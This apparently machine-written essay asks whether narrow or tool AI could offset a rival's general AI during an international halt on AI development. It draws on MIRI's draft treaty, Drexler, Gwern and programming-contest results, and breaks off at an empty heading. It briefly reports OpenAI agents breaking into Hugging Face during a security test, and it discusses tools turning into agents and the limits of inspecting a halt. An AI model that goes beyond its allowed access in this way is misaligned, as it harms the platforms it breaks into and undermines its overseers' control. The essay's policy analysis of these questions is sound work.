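# Whether Permitted Tool AI Can Offset a Rival's General AI During a Halt

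## What AI could halting states still build and use?

A halt is an agreement or policy under which states stop building more capable general artificial intelligence (AI) but continue some other AI work. People who propose a halt mostly fear that companies will soon build systems that outthink humans and that nobody can control. Hardly any of them want to give up AI altogether. They would let states keep developing systems for particular jobs, such as finding drugs or detecting intruders on a computer network, and several would also let everyone keep running existing general models.

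A halt may not cover everyone. The United States and its allies might stop while China carries on, or both sides might stop while a third state, or a secret laboratory inside one of the two, carries on. The halting states would still have their drone software, intrusion detectors and protein models, but the rival would have all of that plus general systems that improve every year. A government has little reason to stop if it expects that its tools could not make up for the general systems it lacks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about one proposed slowdown, Washington hesitates because analysts keep insisting that China will gain a dangerous strategic advantage if America slows down alone.

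The halting states might start ahead of their rival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The paper presenting it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together and enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The leading states would therefore have the best models in the world when such a halt began, and the trouble would start when the rival surpassed those models and kept improving its own.

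### Tools and agents

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or field. Examples include AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Tool AI is a looser term. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), defines it as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Under this definition, a system we can control may qualify however broad its abilities are. AlphaFold qualifies, and so does a general language model that answers a chemist's questions and does nothing between them.

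A general agent plans and acts by itself across many kinds of task. Given a one-line request, a current coding agent can read through a company's software, write the change, run the tests and fix whatever it broke. The same model can then research a market or draft a contract. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more capable than this, performing essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence yet. In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, it arrives in 2040 because the US and China agree to slow down, and would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

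Passive tools and agents differ less than these definitions suggest. Tegmark himself points out that developers already surround language models with long-term memory, compilers and databases, and chain many calls to the model. Much of what turns a passive model into an agent is this surrounding software. A rule that general models must stay passive therefore largely governs how people use them, and an inspector who looked only at the model file might not be able to tell whether anyone was breaking it.

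### What the proposals allow

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they limit the size of the training run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). No one in the coalition could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance with all their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

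A limit on computing alone would become less effective over time, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today. They would therefore also restrict research that makes general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Under these restrictions, a halting state's hardware and models would barely improve.

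Work on particular applications would stay legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Scher and colleagues want to encourage such work, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The coalition's technical body could let a medical or self-driving project exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

Those examples are all civilian. A military developer could presumably claim the same exemption for a drone-guidance network, but above 10^22 FLOP it would have to open its code and training data to the coalition's staff and get the other superpower's approval. Washington and Beijing might approve each other's systems if a rival frightened them both, but it is otherwise hard to imagine either approving the other's best targeting software. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring of chips at sensitive sites, but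 it still requires approval. A lot of defence AI might therefore have to stay under the 10^22 line.

The draft is more generous about existing models. Data centres could go on running the versions of ChatGPT and its competitors that people already use. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP threshold. Many had weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone could download, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people using those. But owners could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to modify a pre-halt model, which would rule out heavy retraining. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that limit is one per cent of the original compute, which may well be enough to adapt the model to a hospital or an air-defence unit.

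It is less clear whether owners could improve an old model without retraining it. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting, and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. But their notes list better algorithms for running models among the research to ban. The coalition's technical body would have to decide whether new agent software fell under the exclusion or the ban.

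In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would place few restrictions on systems with only one of these properties. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable; a small language model, which is only general; and AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he thinks they need serious management. He would ban systems that have all three to a high degree.

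Halting states could still build many kinds of AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre would allow smart, general, passive "oracles", general systems at human but not superhuman level, and composites in which people supervise several AI components working together. For national security, he proposes that instead of racing to AGI, the US government fund security mechanisms inside AI chips, mathematical proofs that features such as an off-switch work, AI tools that rewrite existing software into provably secure form, and a national effort in AI-assisted science.

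Aguirre does use compute limits as a backstop, and they show how much two halts can differ. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* sets a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver. The table compares his training ceiling with MIRI's limits. Its middle column gives the time a run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The times assume the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

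| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | What it marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | a week | Monitoring begins, for Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | ten weeks | Their cap on retraining a pre-halt model |
| 10^24 | 2 years | Their ban on new training |
| 3 × 10^24 | 6 years | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025 |
| 10^25 | 20 years | About 30 models had passed this by 2025, GPT-4 first |
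| 10^27 | 2,000 years | The example ceiling in Keep the Future Human |

The count of 30 models comes from MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, a plain-language version of the treaty with the same thresholds. Nobody could train another DeepSeek-V3 with 2025 methods under MIRI's limits, but Aguirre's ceiling would let developers train a model far larger than GPT-4, as long as they kept it from combining his three properties.

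Tegmark sets no compute limit. He advises going "full steam ahead" with every AI tool that meets national safety standards, much as regulators allow drugs and aircraft that pass the relevant tests. AGI would fail those standards for now because nobody knows how to control it, and he would apply them to development as well as sale. A company that solved control could go ahead. He counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders don't want to lose control of their technology. Commanders surely do want control, but that doesn't guarantee they have it, and a state in a hurry could stretch his category to cover many more systems.

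*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its rules concern what a system can do. States would ban AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can break out of the environment their operators put them in, and developers would have to show that their models are bounded and predictable. The group's later campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, asks national legislatures for similar bans on the deliberate development of superintelligence and on dangerous capabilities. These rules could allow sufficiently limited general systems but might prohibit some narrow ones. For example, a program that is very good at breaking into computers, which defenders want for testing their own networks, may also be good at breaking out of the computer it runs on.

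*AI 2040* prefers a managed slowdown but also sketches a shutdown, Plan S. Frontier research would stop worldwide by 2030. Data centres and existing models would keep running, while American and Chinese auditors inside each other's projects checked that nobody was doing large new training runs. Research into better algorithms would stop too. *AI 2040* expects this to slow AI progress at least tenfold, and says the deal would plausibly collapse within a decade.

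### Three different toolkits

"The halting states keep their tools" can mean at least three things. A water company, for example, has to keep intruders out of the software that runs its pumps. If the halt permits only narrow systems, the company can use a detector that has learned what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic looks abnormal. If the halt also permits passive general tools, the company's engineers can paste a suspicious file into a language model, ask what the file does and get a suggested repair, which they then test and install themselves. They work faster than before, but their number still limits how much they can do. If the company may also run pre-halt models as agents, a hundred copies can search its entire code base for flaws overnight and write and test patches, and the engineers can decide in the morning which to accept.

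None of the five plans clearly limits states to narrow systems, though people often take "tool AI" to mean only those. MIRI's draft comes closer to a narrow-only rule above its main limit, where a developer would need a special exemption. Tegmark and Aguirre both allow narrow systems and passive general tools. MIRI's draft and Plan S also allow models that existed before the halt, including agents. *A Narrow Path* could fall into either group, depending on whether the models existing at the time passed its capability tests.

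Aguirre is a thousand times more permissive than MIRI about new training, but quite possibly stricter about existing agents. Writing in March 2025, he thought tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of that time. His rule applies to a system based on three properties, regardless of when it was trained. A capable agent from late 2026 has a fair amount of all three, so a state that followed him strictly might have to restrict models that MIRI's treaty would leave running.

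The difference between these toolkits was modest when most of the sources were written. In 2025 a pre-halt model was a good chatbot and a coding assistant that needed a lot of supervision. Coding agents took over much of software work in early 2026, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. As of December 2026, public models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. A state that stopped now and kept its models would still have general agents. It would compete against the rival's new agents with old agents and new narrow tools, which is a much better position than having only the tools. It could also run its agents on more chips, because those that now train new models would be free.

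Frozen models probably have a lot of unused value. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argued that AI frozen at its current abilities would still transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. He wants a slowdown, so he has a reason to understate what it would sacrifice. But he also expects more from future AI than most forecasters do, and his estimate covers only the frozen models, not any new narrow systems.

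The rival can use pre-halt models too. It can download the open ones and may manage to steal some of the others, so these models raise the minimum capability of both sides. The rival also has time to study their weaknesses. Scher and colleagues note that people can still get around the safeguards of frontier models fairly easily, and a state allowed only light retraining can't count on fixing that.

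A more serious difficulty comes from MIRI's own reasoning. Scher and colleagues were relaxed about existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. They warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use or automate much of AI development, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. Such controls would be more invasive and harder to verify. Inspectors can recognise a big training run by its heavy traffic between chips, but they would find it far harder to tell a thousand agents repairing a bank's software from a thousand designing a better training algorithm.

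The relaxed assumption is now doubtful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Rodriguez suggested that OpenAI would learn from the incident and make a repeat much less likely. Kokotajlo replied that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. If states had to limit the use of such models, they would get less from the most valuable AI the halt leaves them. They might license the models for defence and science and forbid them for AI research, but that would depend on the kind of inspection that MIRI thinks might become impossible.

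### What would count as an offset

To offset a rival's capability is to use other capabilities to deny the rival the strategic gain from it. For example, a state with no aircraft carriers can offset an enemy's carriers with missiles that keep them far from its coast. The state still hasn't matched the enemy's capability, but the enemy can't use its carriers as it intended.

People who argue about tool AI tend to switch between different standards of success. The most demanding is matching, which requires the halting states to do whatever the rival does with general AI, using their own tools, at about the same time and at a bearable cost. They would have to find the same drugs and software flaws, and their factories would have to produce as much. The missile state does not meet this standard.

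Denial is a less demanding goal, because the rival may grow richer and pull ahead in science so long as it can't use its lead to conquer or coerce the halting states. Those states must prevent a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty relies on stopping the rival, don't think defensive technology can guarantee even denial against superintelligence. They expect at least one new weapon or technique, possibly biological, to be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. They also worry about the period when attackers have a new capability and defenders haven't yet fixed every vulnerability.

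Voters, generals and companies in the halting states also have to be willing to tolerate a halt. A country could be safe from invasion and still watch a neighbour cure diseases that it can't, and its government might not survive many years of that. MIRI's draft agreement lets a state leave with twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Public calm would be little evidence of successful denial, however, because a rival with a secret lead has every reason to keep its neighbours comfortable until it is ready to use that lead.

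Tegmark makes the boldest case that permitted tools would be enough. He claims that AGI adds little value at present beyond what tool AI will deliver. In his view, tools can speed up medicine, cut road deaths, improve energy technology, make goods cheaper and tailor education, which covers almost everything people are excited about. If he is right, the halting states would come close to matching the rival and would mostly meet the easier standards too. Aguirre largely agrees. He thinks human scientists with powerful tools can do the work, though he admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback.

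Nearly all their examples would stay valuable if they came late. A cancer drug that arrives five years after the rival's still saves lives, but a software patch that arrives a day after the attack may be worth nothing. Tegmark was also describing the US and China both adopting safety standards and together pressing everyone else to follow, so he wasn't comparing a halting state with a rival that keeps going. He says such a rival would be running a "suicide race" towards a machine it couldn't control. He made the claim in October 2024, when the general models on sale mostly answered questions.

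## Why might general agents do what narrow tools cannot?

People were arguing about tools and agents a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, thought Google Maps was a better model. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

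In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D, then displays A with its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then carries A out. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can have the program display A instead of carrying it out, and Karnofsky expected even AGI to work this way by default. He also thought this would be far safer, because neither calculating nor displaying A gives the program a reason to mislead its user.

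Karnofsky's proposal is for passive general AI, so it offers little support to a state that keeps only narrow systems. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their competitors did. He replied that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. A halt is such a measure, but it doesn't bind the rival.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger. He had once guessed that experts had strong reasons for not worrying about AI, and that the tool-agent distinction might be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he no longer believed this after getting to know the field. The pseudonymous writer Gwern criticized the proposal over how useful tools would be, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents act faster than tools and also learn better.

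### Speed

A tool has to wait for a person to approve its suggestions. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost of waiting. If p is the share of a job that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share gets, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an analyst's report takes ten hours, including one hour of review by a senior colleague, and AI can speed up the other nine. If the AI does that part 10 times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. At 100 times faster, the job goes 9.2 times faster, and the review takes up 92 per cent of the time. No tool can make the job more than ten times faster while the hour of review remains. As the AI improves, dropping the review speeds up the job by a larger factor.

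Many jobs also include physical steps, such as growing cells or letting concrete set. The table shows the maximum speedup AI could give three ten-hour jobs, assuming it does the thinking instantly and can't speed up the physical steps.

| Thinking | Review | Physical work | Limit with review | Limit without review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | none | 10 times | none |
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 times | 2.5 times |
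| 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1.1 times | 1.25 times |

Human review is the bottleneck in the first job, but in the third the rival gains only about an eighth by removing it. Gwern's main example resembles the first job. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. In a five-year drug trial, by contrast, a week of human review hardly matters. The rival's agents might also reduce the time spent on physical work, by needing fewer experiments or running the laboratory with robots.

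Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but a state with a thousand reviewers can run a thousand jobs at once. That helps with screening molecules, but not with work where each step depends on the last. Review can also take much more or less than an hour. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while a committee might need weeks to understand a new tax plan.

People can also supervise without approving every step. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separates participation in research from guidance and monitoring. Participants may slow the process down, but people can set its goals, judge its results or watch for trouble from outside while it runs. Drexler accepts that competition will push states to let machines control missiles and other fast tactical systems, but he thinks leaders will have time to make strategic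 choices, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders can approve fast responses in advance, as the US has done in its nuclear planning for decades.

This works if the halting state's options are about as good as the rival's. Leaders who choose carefully among worse options may still lose to a rival whose systems plan further ahead in war. But Drexler's answer shows that acting fast needn't require generality. A missile interceptor chooses and acts in far less time than an officer needs to read a screen, though it can only intercept missiles. Halting states could build many such narrow agents, but they would be short of systems that combine speed with broad judgement for emergencies that no existing rule covers.

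Gwern adds that keeping people involved eventually makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, including clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a fixed goal. An engineer reviewing a bridge design or a minister reviewing a war plan also has to decide what people want, which Drexler counts as a contribution to the design.

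### Learning

Gwern also objects that an agent can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each question. A tool in Karnofsky's sense uses whatever data it is given.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose an engineer wants to know at what temperature a part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If she tested at random temperatures, she would need on the order of a thousand tests. If she instead tests at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she needs ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites the general result that, in simple problems of this type, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

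A tool could get most of this benefit by suggesting each test. Karnofsky argued that if more data would help, the tool can explain what to collect and why, and people can give it more freedom to collect data as they come to trust it. The engineer then has to approve ten suggestions. If each approval takes an hour and each test takes a minute, the work takes about ten hours with the tool and ten minutes with an agent. If each test takes a day, approval adds about four per cent. So in cases like this, the agent's learning advantage comes from its speed.

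But nobody can approve millions of tries. Gwern points out that a file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the file could never learn to grip. The program has to try something, see what happened and adjust. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves from human games, and became superhuman only when it played against itself.

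But AlphaGo is a narrow system, and it practised inside a computer. Most of Gwern's other examples are also narrow, such as programs that choose which part of an image to examine. Halting states could use nearly all of these techniques. The main exception is software that searches for better ways to build general models, which MIRI's draft would restrict.

General models have also benefited from choosing how long to think. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) recall that developers found a way in autumn 2024 to let models reason for longer before answering, which immediately produced a jump in performance on many difficult problems. That is good evidence for Gwern's view, but a model that reasons for an hour and then only displays its answer would be an agent in Gwern's broad sense and still a passive tool under most halts.

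Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose not to act, in which case it is a tool, and it can do better where acting helps. The strategies open to an agent therefore include all those open to a tool, so the agent's best strategy is at least as good as the tool's.

The proof is valid for the best possible strategies, but training may not find them. A larger set of strategies takes longer to search and contains more ways to go wrong. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for its experiments to be worthwhile. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. A tool may therefore do better on a fixed budget. For example, a hospital with a thousand old scans and no way to get more should probably train a plain predictor. The agent must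 also hold back when acting would do harm, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done but did not.

The proof also doesn't compare general systems with narrow ones. A general agent doesn't necessarily contain AlphaFold, but it can use it, so a better version of the argument compares whole countries. The rival can build every narrow tool that the halting states build, then add general agents that use those tools. It falls behind only if the agents take too much money and talent away from the tools, or if it loses control of the agents.

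### Whether a tool would stay a tool

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, imagines asking a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The AI itself is one of those resources, and may be the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by having people consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that they end up acting on its behalf.

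Commenters under the post replied that a tool given a finite task would finish it and stop, and that engineers would develop powerful tools gradually from earlier ones that had never behaved like this. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. He also called it a toy example and left open how far it applies to real systems. It can't apply to a protein model, which outputs only protein shapes, but it might apply to the general "oracles" that Aguirre would allow, if they were good enough at planning.

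This can happen without any hidden motive. An official who spends all day carrying out an oracle's excellent plans by hand can see that connecting the oracle to the computer would be quicker. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs on harder tasks tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their makers intended, because long tasks require initiative. Halting states would have to resist this shift toward agents at every office that used a general model. They would have less trouble with narrow systems, which can't do much even with more freedom.

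### Breadth

Speed and learning by trial don't explain why generality should matter, since narrow systems can have both. One reason it may matter is that military commanders and ministers don't know in advance what they will need. Somebody must notice a task, define it and gather data before anyone can build a narrow tool for it. If a new crop disease appears, a general agent can start the same day by reading the literature, ordering samples and writing whatever software it needs. No specialised system for the disease would exist yet, though one may eventually do each of these things better.

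Pruet and colleagues argue from the history of AI that when people can measure success at a problem, deep learning will solve it, given enough data and computing power. A halting state could therefore build narrow tools for any well-defined task that it knew about in advance. These might do very well at spotting tumours or guiding drones. They would do worse with surprises, or with tasks where nobody can say what a good answer looks like, although general models have also improved fastest where there is a clear right and wrong.

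General models also tend to improve in many fields at once. Pruet and colleagues report that marked gains in mathematics, coding and writing usually arrive together. They conclude that if this continues, the first group to reach one important threshold will be the first to reach many. The halting states would then need separate programmes for chemistry, logistics, code and every other field, each with its own data and staff, while the rival would improve in all of these fields with one new model. The halting states could also misjudge which programmes to fund.

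The correlation is real, but it comes from comparing general models with earlier general models, so it doesn't show whether the newest one beats a specialised system in the specialist's own field. It may partly arise because the big laboratories work on mathematics, code and writing at the same time and release the results together. Pruet and colleagues also work for a company that sells general models. They themselves discuss a different possibility, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. Halting states could prepare for a lead in a few areas much more easily than for a lead in everything, provided they guessed the areas correctly.

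### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler argues that a growing collection of bounded systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, could do everything that makes an AGI agent attractive, without any single general agent. In his view, people want AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, and no service needs every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but developing one is also a series of tasks: defining its purpose, designing it, training it, testing it, and correcting it after release. Developers can automate those tasks piece by piece.

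Drexler's example of engineering design shows how the parts would fit together. One system talks with the client about what she wants, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. The client chooses among the designs, and a shared library keeps the good ones for later projects. Engineering firms already divide the work roughly this way, and he argues that an AGI agent would need the same parts inside it, where nobody could see them. When the parts are separate, developers can test each one, replace it, or use a competitor's system to look for its mistakes.

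Drexler also answers Gwern's point about learning with the example of self-driving cars, which act on their own but are trained centrally. The maker collects experience from the whole fleet, trains one improved driver, tests it, and sends it to every car. N cars sharing their experience gather a given amount N times faster than one car would. Halting states could improve drones or hospital software the same way, and the process doesn't require a general agent.

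Other parts of Drexler's case have held up less well. He described the AI systems of the time as "notoriously narrow" and doubted that one system could efficiently learn radically different tasks, given how badly learning transferred even between similar games. A single language model now converses, translates, writes software and does advanced mathematics. Combining specialist systems may still be safer, but it no longer looks like the obviously easier way to cover a wide range of tasks.

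Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defends tools on other grounds in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but with a forklift he would be stronger than her. He thinks of large language models as forklifts for intelligence. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, they have no goals, and any person or program can use one for its own ends.

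In the comments, Barak applies this to Gwern's argument. A model might need trillions of small adjustments in training, and developers can't make that many by having it act in the world and waiting for a reward. Instead, they train it to predict existing text, then add a small amount of further training and instructions to make it a chatbot or an agent. By his estimate, prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computing. He concludes that most of the intelligence comes from the predictive model, a tool that many kinds of agent can share. Developers have since moved much more of their training to reinforcement learning, so prediction's share is probably lower today.

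Barak says that agents are useful and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. Another commenter replied that a good predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition will make people do it. Barak had already said in the post that people could turn GPT into an agent.

If Barak is right, a halting state that keeps its pre-halt models keeps the product of the training that took the most computing. It could also adapt them within MIRI's retraining limit, which for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is ten times the share Barak gives to everything after prediction training. But Barak also holds that intelligence rises with the computing that goes into a model, and only the rival can train larger models every year. A state with only narrow systems wouldn't have even a pre-halt model of the kind Barak has in mind, because those models are as general as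 the internet text they learn to predict.

### Who joins the services together?

If people have to move work from one service to the next, the time they take also limits how much faster the whole project can go, by Amdahl's law. Suppose a project passes through twenty services, and at each handover someone spends half an hour checking one system's output and preparing it for the next. The project then takes ten hours even if every service is instant. That delay is acceptable when developing a new alloy but far too long in a battle.

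Software could join the narrow tools together. Drexler suggests describing each task as a long list of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar lists, and sending each new task to the service whose list is closest. Shops already match customers to products this way, and by 2019 a program could search more than ten million such lists in about a millisecond. If no suitable service exists, Drexler proposes that a further layer of systems build one on demand. The first use would be slow and costly, since the new service needs data and training. For harder gaps, he imagines systems that do AI research themselves, searching for new designs and training methods.

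A fixed set of tools with a program that chooses between them is still fairly narrow. An inspector could list everything it does, and it would fail at anything not on the list. If it can also build the tools it lacks, it is general. Drexler considers broad, integrated AI services of this kind to be general artificial intelligence, and says that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" means in effect the same as "general" in AGI. He also sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that linked services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

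Drexler was arguing about how to build general AI and never claimed that his system would be allowed under a halt. The part of it that fills the gaps would probably break the rules of *A Narrow Path*, because it is AI that improves other AI, and those of MIRI's draft, because it extends general abilities. Aguirre's supervised composites would be allowed, but people would again have to take part in the handovers.

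Under MIRI's draft or Plan S, the halting states could use a pre-halt model to connect their narrow tools. It could read the manual for a new protein tool, run it, pass the results to a simulator and write the code that links the two. It could also train small narrow models to fill some of the gaps, within the computing limits. This is much better than having people pass results between tools twenty times by hand. But the rival's newer agents could use the same tools, and would probably notice more cases where no existing tool fits.

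## Can specialised systems keep up in science and mathematics?

Narrow AI has its best record in natural science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to experimental accuracy, in that year's CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs.

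Specialised AI has also done well in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which DeepMind released in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now. Running 40 of these steps in sequence produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast beat the European weather centre's main conventional model on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. In 2025 the centre began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one.

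Halting states could keep building systems like AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict it. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 newer chips, or at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A successor trained with 40 times as much compute would still be under the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, though inspectors would have to approve it.

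Specialised systems do well at these tasks partly because the data are plentiful and the measure of success is clear. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures. For each one, the training program could compare the predicted positions of the atoms with the true ones and adjust the model to reduce the error. The designers could also build in what they knew, for example that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. Training on general internet text would probably add little.

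But contest programming also has plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and there general models overtook the specialists.

### Programming contests

OpenAI compared three of its own systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The first, o1, was a general model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Engineers trained it further on programming problems and designed a strategy for it by hand. Under this strategy, the system split each problem into its scored subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each one. It then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on the same test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. The third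 system, o3, was the next general model and had no such strategy.

The table gives their ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, with the older GPT-4o for comparison.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
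| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems under the same limit of 50 submissions, and o3 scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 generated only about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 developed a checking method that nobody had designed for it. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared the two outputs.

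In this comparison, the more general model is also the newer one. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and on newer data, so the results don't show how well an o3 specialised for contests would have done. Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi added 541 points to its rating, and o3 then scored another 510 points higher without any specialising. Halting states could specialise any model they already had, but only the rival could train a new general model like o3.

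In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia have since shown how much specialising can improve a general model. They started with a small one that scored 130 on the 2025 olympiad problems. Training on worked solutions raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. When the model was allowed to submit ten programs at a time and revise its work using the scores, it reached 468 after five rounds, above the gold threshold of 438. A much larger version took the 2026 problems live, as an unofficial entrant, and scored 535, compared with 498 for the best human contestant.

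Both specialists began as general models and learned from worked solutions that other general models wrote. GLM-5.2, which wrote some of those solutions, scored 66 per cent on the 2025 problems with a single attempt at each, against 59 per cent for the large specialist that had learned from it.

A halting state that kept its pre-halt models could do the same. Ficek and colleagues trained a large model with 55 billion active parameters on 477,642 of DeepSeek's solutions. Even if every solution was as long as their set-up allowed, the training would have taken about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). That is within MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP for modifying an old model. A state with only narrow systems would lack both the model to train and the model that produces the solutions.

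### From olympiads to formal proof

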